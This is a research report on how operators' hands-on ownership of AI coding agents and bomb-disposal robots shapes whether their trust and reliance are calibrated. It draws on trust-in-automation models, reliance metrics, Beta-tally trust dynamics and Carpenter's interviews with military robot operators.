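# Hands-on ownership of AI systems and the accuracy of operator trust

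## What it means for an operator's trust to be accurate

Research on trust in automation studies when people depend on machines and whether they are right to do so. Much of the older work concerns autopilots, ship navigation and industrial plants, while much of the newer work concerns AI systems that advise a person or act on that person's behalf. In all of these settings, an operator runs or supervises the system and can accept, correct or stop what it does. Operators are often close to their systems because they built, configured or maintain them, or work with them every day. This report calls that closeness "hands-on ownership", whether or not the operator legally owns the system. It teaches operators the system's faults, but it can also lead them to think well of the system for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

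Suppose a programmer has spent six months using the same AI coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands largely on its own. She wrote its standing instructions and knows its usual mistakes. The agent has just written a script to move customer records into a new database, and her screen shows a request for permission to run it. Reading the script properly would take ten minutes, and nearly everything the agent has produced so far has worked. She has to decide whether to read it before responding to the request.

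Some people in her position admit that they would not check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started verifying again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Skipping the check may be careless, or it may be a sensible way to save ten minutes. That depends on how often the agent gets scripts of this kind wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether she would spot it if she looked.

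### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation, delegating a task or leaving a result unchecked. Lee and See connect the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a programmer who believes that an agent's last few scripts worked expects the next one to work, and so intends to approve it.

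Trust, in Lee and See's phrase, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator with a deadline five minutes away may approve a script she distrusts, and she may read one she trusts completely because a company rule requires it. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect how much she relies on the system.

Recent measurements suggest that trust guides behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. More surprisingly, in a 1993 experiment that Lee and See recount, people whose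 questionnaire answers marked them as prone to complacency caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for everyone else. One experiment does not prove that trusting people are better at monitoring, but it does make it risky to infer how well operators watch a machine from what they say about it.

### Calibration and the ways it fails

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and how dependable the system is in the case at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system's performance warrants, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See add two properties that matter for people who know a machine well. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a good system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to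 the system as a whole.

Suppose the coding agent gets 98 in 100 small edits right but only 80 in 100 database scripts. A programmer who expects it to get 95 in 100 right on every kind of job may be about right on average but badly overestimates it on database scripts. If six months of experience make the programmer's trust more accurate, one would hope they do so by teaching the programmer which jobs the agent is more likely to get wrong.

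In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used parallel terms for behaviour, calling overreliance on automation misuse and neglect of it disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attributed disuse commonly to false alarms, and argued that designers and managers make both misuse and disuse more likely when they automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people.

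Misuse takes two forms that are easy to confuse. Complacency is a monitoring failure in which the operator watches a usually dependable system less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is a decision failure in which she relies on the machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for herself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The programmer is complacent if she no longer opens the agent's logs. She shows automation bias if she sees an error message but approves the script anyway because the agent's summary lists every test as passed. Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, can contribute to both, and permission prompts seem likely to cause it. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than the alternative. Rejecting good recommendations is as much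 a calibration failure as accepting bad ones, though the damage is usually harder to see.

### Four things inside hands-on ownership

Experience of the system, or familiarity, is the part most likely to improve calibration, since it is the only part that consists of evidence about the machine. Even so, one should not confuse it with skill at the task. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent whose output sometimes contained a planted fault, a known error inserted on purpose to measure whether the operator catches it. Experience with agentic AI tools bore no detectable relation to catching the faults that the automatic checks missed. Skill in Python, the programming language of the tasks, did: beginners resolved 16.7% of these faults and advanced programmers 57.1%. (There were six beginners and seven advanced programmers,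 so the percentages are rough.)

A technician can spend a week configuring a machine without ever seeing it run. The technician may learn something about the machine from this work, but may also come to value it more. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect, in which people value a thing more because they have put successful work into making it.

An operator may also feel that the system is their own. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, observe that people develop this feeling for immaterial objects as well as material ones, so an operator could feel it for a set of prompts as easily as for a truck. They define it, as quoted in *Psychological ownership* (2015), as a state in which people feel that the target, or a piece of it, is "MINE". Earlier work by Pierce and colleagues, described in *Psychological Ownership: Effects and Applications*, named three routes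 to the feeling: controlling the thing, investing oneself in it, and knowing it intimately. Experience and work can therefore produce the feeling, but they are distinct from it. *Antecedents and Consequences of Collective Psychological Ownership* measures the routes separately and validates each measure on two samples of team workers, of 210 and 140 people.

Attachment, finally, is an emotional bond with a particular machine. Some bomb-disposal operators, for example, have felt distress at losing a robot. People can use, configure and feel responsible for a system without becoming attached to it, as many people do with office software.

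The distinction matters because the four could affect trust in different ways. If long-serving operators overtrust their machines, the cause might be affection, pride in their own handiwork, or a long run without failures, and each would call for a different remedy. A study that only compares "owners" with "non-owners" cannot distinguish between these causes.

### One hundred recommendations

Suppose the agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The programmer accepts 88 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so she catches only 2 of the 10 errors. Her approval rate is 96%, and if we compared it only with the agent's 90% accuracy, her trust would look just slightly too high.

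Other operators could reach the same 96% with quite different judgement:

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Approval rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer | 88 | 8 | 96% | 2 |
| A better checker | 90 | 6 | 96% | 4 |
| One who rejects only good advice | 86 | 10 | 96% | 0 |

An approval rate adds the good advice accepted (88 recommendations for the programmer) to the bad advice accepted (8), although the first number should be high and the second low. The total doesn't show how much of each she accepted. Judging whether her trust is accurate requires both the share of good advice she accepted (98%) and the share of bad advice she rejected (20%). Neither share is enough alone, because an operator could score 100% on the first by approving everything, or on the second by refusing everything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*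 (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) criticizes the research literature for the same problem. Of the 22 experiments it reviewed, 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether they were right to agree.

Conversely, operators who are equally good at spotting errors can have very different approval rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells errors from sound output) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error on given evidence). In the simplest version of the theory, which assumes normally distributed evidence with equal spread, the programmer's figures imply a sensitivity of about 1.2, where 0 is guessing. Someone with that sensitivity but no lean towards approval would catch about 7 of the 10 errors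 but also reject about 25 of the 90 good recommendations, lowering the approval rate to about 68%. That is an improvement only if a wrong approval does more than about four and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. A wrong approval probably does that much harm when it affects a customer database, but not when it affects the wording of a code comment.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a stricter measure in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They count reliance only where the person's own answer would have differed from the AI's, because when the two agree, following the advice doesn't show whether the person relied on it. Suppose the programmer and the agent would have agreed in 80 of the 100 cases and been right in 78 of those. In the remaining 20, the agent was right 12 times and she was right 8 times. All four of her rejections fall among these 20,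 so she followed the agent in the other 16. She accepted ten good recommendations and rejected two bad ones, so she ended up right in 12 cases, the same number as if she had always followed the agent.

If the details of each case were enough to show who was right, a perfect judge would follow the agent 12 times and score 20. A judge who had to follow it 16 times, as the programmer did, but could choose the best 16 cases would score 16. Half of the programmer's shortfall of 8 therefore comes from following the agent too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other half, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling her to be more sceptical addresses only the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, she needs to know better where the agent fails, and hands-on experience might teach her that.

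*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a serious objection to grading operators by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person chooses well by deferring to the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. The paper would judge reliance by whether the operator could expect the AI to do better than she would, given what she knew. This is a good point, and it means that a single approved error doesn't show that the operator was wrong to rely on the AI. The objection is weaker when anyone who looks can see the errors. In the coding experiment, participants could have found the planted faults that passed the automatic checks by reading the code or running their own tests, but they resolved only 28 of 71.

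### What the studies measure

Research on closeness between people and machines reports four outcomes: liking, stated trust, reliance and errors caught. Interviews with bomb-disposal operators mainly provide evidence of affection and stated trust. Experiments on building things tend to measure how much people like or value what they made, and experiments on human-likeness often add a trust questionnaire. Logs of coding agents record approvals and interruptions, which indicate reliance, but usually not which actions were wrong. Accident investigations, experiments with planted faults and some comparisons of experts with novices come closest to measuring errors caught.

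Only reliance and errors caught are direct evidence of calibration, and reliance is evidence only when someone knows which recommendations were right. Liking and stated trust might affect calibration but don't measure it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much empirical work measures trust as one overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and what the system can do. Confidence is no better a substitute, since 34 of the 43 planted faults that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to resolve came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

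A single score can mislead even when it takes correctness into account. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more inclined to follow the AI, which raises the score when the AI is mostly right, but did not measurably help them tell good advice from bad.

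Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibration requires a known right answer, which many medical, legal and personal decisions lack. The concept works best for questions like whether a script corrupts records, and anyone who applies it to whether the company needed a new database is measuring something else.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and the review describes the development of reliance over time as under-explored. So the experiments that measure reliance most carefully have mostly studied people who had not used the system before, and most of what is known about operators who have worked with one for months comes from less precise measures.

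## Models of how experience can improve trust or distort it

Few long studies have followed people working with one system, so formal models are a useful guide to how months of experience should affect an operator's trust, and to which conditions must hold for that trust to be accurate. The simplest models treat trust as a running tally of successes and failures.

### Trust as a running tally

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) represent trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, determine its shape. Each success by the system adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. Expected trust is α/(α + β).

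An operator with no opinion could start at α = 1 and β = 1, written Beta(1,1), which gives an expected trust of 0.5. Suppose both weights are 1 and a coding agent completes 18 of its first 20 jobs. Then α is 19, β is 3 and trust is 19/22, or 0.864. One more failure would lower it to 0.826. After 200 jobs with the same success rate, one more failure would lower trust by less than half a percentage point, because each new result has less effect as the record grows.

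What an operator has heard about a system can set her starting level of trust. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models perceived reliability as a weighted average of the accuracy she was told and the accuracy she has seen. This amounts to the same tally of successes (α) and failures (β), started from different values. If she hears "95% accurate" and gives that claim the same weight as 20 observed jobs, she starts with α = 19 and β = 1. After she sees 18 successes in 20 jobs, her trust is 37/40, or 0.925.

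In Guo and Yang's model, trust in a system with true reliability r eventually approaches r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f), where w_s and w_f are the weights of a success and a failure. For any system that sometimes works and sometimes fails, this equals r only if the two weights are equal. In one of their illustrations, a failure weighs 2.5 times as much as a success. With those weights, trust in a system that works 90% of the time settles at 0.783, and more experience does not correct it. For trust to be accurate, the system must also stay the same, and the operator must see enough jobs and learn how each one really turned out.

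Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that flagged possible threats. Each person reported their trust after every one of 100 trials. The model used a person's first ten reports and every tenth report after that, and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did. The model did not fit everyone: some people's trust fluctuated, and four reported very low trust almost throughout. The session lasted only about an hour, and the model predicts stated trust, which may differ from how closely people check the drones' work.

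### Failures too rare to meet

Suppose the agent has run 60 times without a fault. If it really failed 5% of the time, the chance of 60 clean runs would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the record only just rules out that rate at the usual 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that surgeons use a shortcut the statistician Hanley gave in 1983. After n cases without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n.

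The tally gives a more reassuring figure. Starting from Beta(1,1), 60 successes give trust of 61/62, which implies a failure rate of 1.6%. This is compatible with the 5% figure, because 1.6% is a best guess and 5% is roughly the worst rate that the record leaves plausible. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using whatever else one knows, and warn that deliberately cautious bounds can lead to poor decisions later. Other people's records can be more informative than another month of the programmer's own. If she knows that similar agents failed in 5 of 100 similar jobs, and gives those jobs the same weight as her own, her estimate becomes 5/160, or 3.1%.

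Rarer failures are even harder to learn from. If an agent does something disastrous once in 500 jobs, about two-thirds of operators will not see it in their first 200 jobs. The other third will see it at least once, so their observed rate will be at least two and a half times the true one. Personal experience would leave most operators slightly too trusting and a minority too wary.

### When checking less is correct

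An operator may be right to leave work unread, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates when. Suppose a draft contains a defect with probability q, and finding it takes κ minutes on average, with the same chance of success in each minute of looking. Repairing the defect takes R minutes, while dealing with it later if it is missed takes someone c minutes. The first minute of checking then saves roughly q(c − R)/κ minutes. That is more than the minute spent only if q is above κ/(c − R), so below this threshold checking isn't worthwhile. With Lijo's figures of 5 minutes to find a defect, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with it if it escapes, the threshold is about 0.85%.

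If an escaped defect wastes one hour instead of ten, the threshold rises to 10%. The coding agent described earlier gets 2% of small edits and 20% of database scripts wrong. If a bad edit wastes an hour and a bad script wastes ten, the programmer should leave the edits unread and spend about 16 minutes on each script. She would then be monitoring the edits exactly as much as the error rate and the stakes justify, even though someone who watched her approve hundreds of them unread might call her complacent.

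People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with verification when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. It calls shallow review "the rational response" when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. They can feel remote because someone else bears them. A reviewer who personally loses one hour of a ten-hour clean-up has a threshold of 10%, while her employer's is 0.85%. Shallow review may therefore be rational for her and still cause her employer substantial losses.

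Lijo's rule also assumes that the operator knows q. Before she could justify giving up checks, she would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors, which would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

Some checks are worth making even below the threshold. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an agent's steps, concludes that as errors become rare, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping trust calibrated. Checking may also preserve the operator's ability to judge the work. In Trattner's theory, people learn to evaluate claims mainly by checking them themselves, so an assistant that seems infallible may leave them worse at judging claims without its help. Trattner has simulated this effect but not yet tested it on people.

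### Errors that count as successes

The tally counts only the failures that the operator notices. An error she misses is added to α as a success. If the agent gets 5% of jobs wrong, an operator who catches 80% of the errors sees an error rate of 4%, while one who catches 20% sees a rate of 1%. Checking less carefully therefore makes the agent look more reliable, which seems to justify checking even less.

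With these figures, Lijo's formula implies that two operators with the same agent could end up checking it very differently, each acting sensibly on what she had seen. Suppose an escaped error means ten hours lost, and each operator takes the error rate she sees to be the true one. An operator who sees 4% should check each job for nearly 8 minutes. That would catch about 79% of the errors, so her estimate would settle at 3.9%. An operator who sees 1% should check for less than a minute, which would catch about 15% of the errors. She would then see an error rate of about 0.8%, which is below the threshold, and would stop checking altogether.

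The outcome also depends on how good the agent is. If its true error rate is 3%, the operator should check each job for about 6 minutes. But even if she starts there and measures the error rate she sees over many jobs before each adjustment, she will stop checking after seven adjustments. This could be one reason code reviewers check less over time, although a log would look the same if their confidence had grown from good evidence. The operator could avoid this decline if she knew what share of errors she catches, for example from planted faults. If she sees a 1% error rate and knows she catches a fifth of errors, she can work out that the true rate is about 5%.

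*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accurate trust depends on learning the outcome. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could then change their answers. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Participants' reliance tended to start high and fall only when they saw evidence of errors.

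Participants had only five conversations, and the questions were so hard that people in a pretest got only 47% of them right when choosing between two options. Participants could seldom have spotted the errors without help. A programmer gets more feedback, because a bad script often crashes, but she may get none from a script that runs normally and corrupts one record in a thousand. Skill can partly make up for missing feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people adjusted to a human adviser without being told the answers, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own.

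Operators can inspect an AI system's work and still miss its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. An operator who missed such errors would record the flawed work as a success that she had checked.

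### A record that no longer applies

Guo and Yang assume that a system's ability stays constant, a limitation they acknowledge. This is a poor assumption for AI systems, since a supplier can replace the model inside an agent overnight. Suppose an agent has completed 285 of 300 jobs, giving the operator trust of 0.947, and an update then lowers its true reliability to 80%. After another 50 jobs, 10 of them failures, the operator's trust is still 0.926. A new operator who saw only those 50 jobs would have trust of 0.788. The experienced operator's estimate is less accurate because it still includes the 300 jobs from before the update.

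An operator could count only her last 50 jobs, but even if all 50 succeeded, a failure rate of about 6% would still be plausible. If she discards old results fast enough to notice an update, she has too few left to establish that the system is very reliable. It would help her more to know when the supplier changes something, so that she can give the old record less weight from that day on.

A new kind of task can cause the same problem even when the system has not changed. The programmer might assume that database scripts have the same 2% error rate as small edits, when the true rate is 20%. In Lijo's model, if each escaped defect takes ten hours to deal with, this mistake initially saves her about 12 minutes per script, but the time later spent on the extra defects turns the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold would waste only about 7 minutes. An operator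 who is unsure about a new task therefore does better to start with too much suspicion than too little.

An experiment with management consultants, recounted by Lijo, may be a real case of this. Researchers gave the consultants a task that looked ordinary but that the AI model handled badly. Those with the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Overtrust is one explanation, but Lijo points out that the consultants may instead have judged that careful checking wasn't worth the time because little was at stake in an experiment.

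### Failures that owners forgive

An operator who feels that a system is hers might give its failures too little weight. If she counts each of the 2 failures in the agent's first 20 jobs as only half a failure, her trust is 19/21, or 0.905, instead of 0.864. With a system that works 90% of the time, her trust eventually settles at 0.947 instead of 0.900, so more experience would not remove the bias.

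However, it can be right to give a failure less weight. If the programmer traces a failed job to an ambiguous line in her instructions and rewrites the line, that failure is weak evidence about the next job. An outsider who gives it full weight will be too pessimistic. The programmer is wrong to discount a failure when she explains it away and the same kind of failure keeps happening.

Forgiveness could also offset the opposite bias, which is giving failures too much weight. Guo and Yang's participants had no special tie to their drones, and most of them gave failures extra weight. With the 2.5-to-1 weights used earlier, halving the weight of failures would raise trust in the 90% system from 0.783 to 0.878, closer to the correct value of 0.9. Whether forgiveness from ownership harms calibration therefore depends partly on how people weigh failures before they own the system.

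### How working on a machine makes it feel like one's own

Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2001), in *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations*, identify three motives behind the routes by which people come to feel that something is "mine" (control, intimate knowledge and self-investment): the wish to have an effect on one's surroundings, the wish to express who one is, and the need for a place of one's own. They developed the theory further in 2003, drawing on William James, who wrote in 1890 that a man feels triumphant when his possessions prosper and cast down when they fail. They also cite experiments in which people rated objects more favourably because they owned them.

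This is a reason to expect the programmer to forgive her agent's failures, because they would reflect on her. But the theory does not clearly predict forgiveness. Pierce and colleagues expected that people who feel ownership would sometimes take on more responsibility and make personal sacrifices, and sometimes refuse to share information or control. An operator who feels responsible for an agent might check it more closely than anyone else, or might resent a colleague who wants to check it for her.

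All three routes to feeling ownership are also ways of learning about the machine. The programmer controls what the agent may do and can see what happens when she changes a setting. She knows it intimately because she has watched it make mistakes. She invests hours in its instructions and finds out which ones it ignores. Because the same experience teaches her the agent's faults and makes it feel like hers, researchers have to design studies that separate the two effects.

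In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, the economists Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) did this with investments. Participants bought shares in three of six goods that looked identical at the start. Each good had its own fixed probability of rising in price each round. Over 15 rounds, participants saw the price movements of all six and earned a bonus for estimating the probabilities accurately. They therefore had equally good information about the goods they owned and those they didn't, and a Beta tally like the one above gave the correct estimate for each.

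People learned about goods they did not own almost as the tally prescribes, but they overreacted to news about their own goods, becoming too optimistic after price rises and too pessimistic after falls. Attention appears to explain this difference, because people also overreacted to news about goods they did not own when Hartzmark and colleagues asked only about those goods.

These results count against the idea that owners simply discount failures. They suggest that an owner's trust would rise too far after a good week and fall too far after a bad one. But the participants had only a financial stake. They had not built or configured the goods and could not affect how well the goods performed, so two of the three routes to psychological ownership were largely missing. Someone who has spent months working on an agent's instructions has more reason than these participants to excuse its failures.

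A similar experiment with AI agents would randomly assign some operators to configure an agent and give the others identical copies, already configured. Both groups would then see the same successes and failures and review the same output, which would contain planted faults. If the operators who had configured the agent caught fewer faults, the record they had seen could not explain the difference. The experimenters could also vary how many past jobs each operator saw, to isolate the effect of experience.

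## Interviews with bomb-disposal operators about their robots

US military bomb-disposal crews should come to know their robots well and grow attached to them. They drive, clean, charge and repair the same few robots for months, and when a robot can't finish a job, one of them puts on a protective suit and walks up to the bomb. Julie Carpenter, then a doctoral student in education at the University of Washington, recruited 23 of these specialists in 2011 and reported what they told her in *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013). The operators expressed affection for their robots but also a good deal of distrust, and none of those she quotes describes a mission that attachment harmed. Coverage of the study has nonetheless focused on the idea that soldiers love their robots, perhaps enough to endanger a mission.

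The participants were 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, with an average of 13 years of service. Each answered a short questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes, either in a coffee shop or over Skype. Carpenter and a colleague separately labelled the passages in each transcript, compared their labels and looked for patterns. She gave the operators pseudonyms. She told Holland Michel in *The Professor of Robot Love* that she also changed the robots' names, because the profession is so small that a robot's name could have identified its crew.

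### What the robots did

The robots were mostly low tracked vehicles with cameras and an arm that ended in a claw. One model, the PackBot, weighed 42 pounds and was about the size of a lawn mower, according to Brookings' *Robots at War* (2009). Operators drove the robots from a distance while watching video from the cameras. Crews used them to scout ahead, inspect vehicles, pull suspicious objects apart and place explosive charges.

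The robots did little on their own. Some could fold the arm into a preset position on command, and an operator called Omar didn't want them to have any more autonomy than that. He said that if a robot flipped over, he didn't want it to set itself upright until he told it to.

Trust in these interviews therefore mostly concerns hardware, specifically whether the radio link holds, the batteries last and the tracks go where the operator steers them. Someone who supervises an AI agent also has to judge its choices, but these robots made almost none.

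Hands-on ownership also varied within a crew. Marshall, who had led a team, loved being able to send the robot and leave the suit off, but said it was the operator who had to clean and fix it. Carpenter doesn't compare the people who maintained the robots with those who only benefited from them.

### Affection and distrust

Carpenter calls the operators' mixed attitude the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. The operators regard the robot as a critical tool whose abilities and limits they must know thoroughly. They also treat it as part of themselves, or as something like an animal or a person, even though they define it as a machine. In the questionnaire, every participant defined a robot with the word tool, device or machine, or described it as mechanical.

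Brady, a 28-year-old Army sergeant, would coax his crew's robot, which they had named Elly, and call it "honey" while it took explosives apart. Yet he said he wouldn't really be sad to lose a specific robot, because the crew had spares. He would lose what he had learned about it, though. Each robot had quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and if a bomb destroyed one he had used for four months, he would have to "learn a whole new robot."

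Brady has a practical reason to take care of Elly, though an observer could easily put it down to affection. A robot whose quirks he knows is worth more to him than a new one of the same model. His remark also suggests that experience with one robot transfers only partly to another of the same type. An operator should therefore trust a replacement less at first, even if the old robot worked well.

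Other operators talked about their robots in similar ways. Wade called his Fido and looked after it as well as he did his team members. He kept it clean and charged, partly because he knew that if something happened to it, he would have to approach the bomb himself. Ben felt a sense of loss when something happened to a robot, though far less than he would feel if a colleague were hurt. After one of his friends lost a robot to a bomb, someone put up a sign at the base, written in the robot's voice, asking the friend why he had killed it.

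Jed, a Navy team leader, described feeling anger and some melancholy at losing a robot, and relief that the explosion had hit the machine and not the crew. He finished with "Poor little fella." He also said that a younger team he worked with had named some of its robots, while an older team never got round to it. Names may therefore be better evidence of a crew's sense of humour than of any one operator's attachment, and they are even weaker evidence of trust.

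The operators also had complaints. Aaron said that if his crew felt anything towards the robot, it was anger and frustration. The radio link often dropped, and sometimes a robot would start spinning in circles for no reason he could find. Mino had little confidence in one robot because its batteries died or it swerved out of control and hit a wall. Sarah described losing the link for two or three seconds and no longer knowing which way the robot was facing. She had learned to stop, turn the cameras, work out where it was and start again.

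Sarah's routine is probably the clearest example of calibration in the interviews. She kept using the robot, but she expected a particular fault and knew what to do about it. Simon, a senior Marine, said that an operator who doesn't know a robot's limits is "in trouble", and he thought the remedy was more training with the robot.

Aaron and Mino, who complained most, are not among the operators Carpenter quotes as fond of a robot, so the evidence that one person can feel both affection and distrust comes from others. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said he liked robots a lot, then listed the ways they got stuck or tangled, so that he might have to walk out and retrieve them. Simon, who warned about robots' limits, also thought they took on their operators' personalities. These cases show that affection doesn't have to blind an operator to faults, but not how often it does.

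Distrust didn't keep operators from relying on the robots either. They broadly agreed that a crew should send a robot instead of a person whenever possible. An operator could be right both to have a low opinion of a robot and to send it every time, because the right amount of reliance depends on the alternative. If a robot completes only six jobs in ten, sending it first still spares the crew six walks to a bomb, as long as its failures don't make the other four jobs more dangerous. Some participants thought, though, that relying on robots too much would give crews less practice at solving problems without one.

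### How the operators learned the faults

If trust works like a running tally of successes and failures, it becomes accurate only when operators meet enough failures and recognise them. Bomb-disposal crews could do both, because their robots failed often and in obvious ways, such as spinning in circles. The crews also had a strong reason to pay attention, since they might have to finish the job by hand. A programmer whose agent silently corrupts one record in a thousand meets failures less often, is less likely to notice them, and has less reason to watch for them.

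Crews also learned from one another's experience, so an operator could learn from many more jobs than he had done himself. Jed said that when a team came back from a job, everyone gathered to go over what it had done. People who had stayed behind asked whether the team could have handled the job differently and looked for risks it had missed.

Carpenter told Holland Michel that training and work with specific models had made the operators very aware of what the robots could and couldn't do, but they still treated the robots like people or animals. Some robot builders think their technical knowledge keeps them from doing this. Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* (2005) quotes Mark Del Giorno, an engineering executive whose company built a self-driving robot for the Army. He had noticed that each robot seemed to have a personality, but he attributed this to things like loose steering and said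 he was "too close to the code" to think of them as people. Brady also knew about loose controls but still talked to Elly.

Other remarks suggest that closeness to a robot could distort operators' judgment of its reliability. Operators often described a robot as their hands, and Carpenter told Lin (2016), in *Relationships with Robots*, that they sometimes blamed themselves when it failed, even if the cause was mechanical. Carpenter treats this self-blame as a source of stress, but it could also lead operators to trust the robot too much, just as forgiving its failures would. Some self-blame is accurate, because an unskilled driver can make a sound robot fail. Operators are wrong to blame themselves for a dead battery or a lost signal, but Carpenter didn't measure how often they did so.

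*Bots on The Ground*, a Washington Post article (Garreau, 2007), includes Sergeant Michael Maxson's account of a robot his unit called Sgt. Talon. The robot had kept working through several explosions, and the unit always wanted it as its main robot. They promoted it to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts", after the medal for wounded soldiers. During one mission it broke down, and an explosion then destroyed its replacement. Maxson said it was as if Sgt. Talon had shut down because it "knew something bad would happen."

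The crew counted a breakdown in the robot's favour, which is a very clear distortion of its record. However, Maxson may have been half joking, and the crew had good reason to prefer a robot that had survived several blasts. Nothing in Garreau's account suggests that the unit chose Sgt. Talon over a more dependable robot, which would have been evidence of overtrust.

### Does attachment endanger missions?

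The soldiers said that their attachment to their robots didn't affect their performance, and that the chance of losing a robot didn't affect whether they sent it. The dissertation also reports that their decisions weren't affected. Armstrong included the soldiers' answers in a University of Washington news story, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, though its headline reflects the popular worry that an operator who is fond of a robot will hesitate to send it into danger.

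When Carpenter asked whether danger to a robot had ever affected his decisions, Brady said, "yes and no." If nobody knew what pulling on an object would do, he would send the robot, because losing it was much better than losing a human being. But he did take into account that losing the robot would mean having to learn a new machine. Rashad, an Army sergeant, said that crews used robots because they were expendable.

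Carpenter went somewhat beyond this evidence when she told Armstrong that emotional attachment to something "will affect your decision-making." Her dissertation leaves the effect on decisions for further research, and in her interview with Lin she was still asking at what point attachment might cause a hesitation long enough to change an outcome. *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces* (Carpenter, 2016) grew out of the dissertation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

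Some accounts also exaggerated operators' affection for their robots. Holland Michel writes in the introduction that soldiers often "fall in love with their robots". The closest example in the dissertation is Connor's story about his crew of three, who slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the centre aisle. A junior member named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle at night. Connor described this as a joke that kept up morale. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the crew got a replacement and voted on its name.

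Garreau does describe one case in which sympathy for a robot halted its work. Mark Tilden, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had built a many-legged mine-clearing robot that lost a leg each time it set off a mine. During an Army test in Arizona, it kept going until it was dragging itself along on its one remaining leg. The colonel in command couldn't bear to watch, called the test inhumane and ordered it to stop.

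This is a weak example of the danger, because the colonel was running a test and nobody's safety depended on the robot. Nothing suggests that he had ever worked with it. Tilden, who had built it, was delighted with its performance and asked why the test had to end. If anything, the story suggests that an onlooker is more likely than someone who understands the machine to pity it. The story also comes from Tilden, and it suits a view he held. He told The Independent that a minesweeping robot must not look cute, because people would get attached to it and then refuse to send it out.

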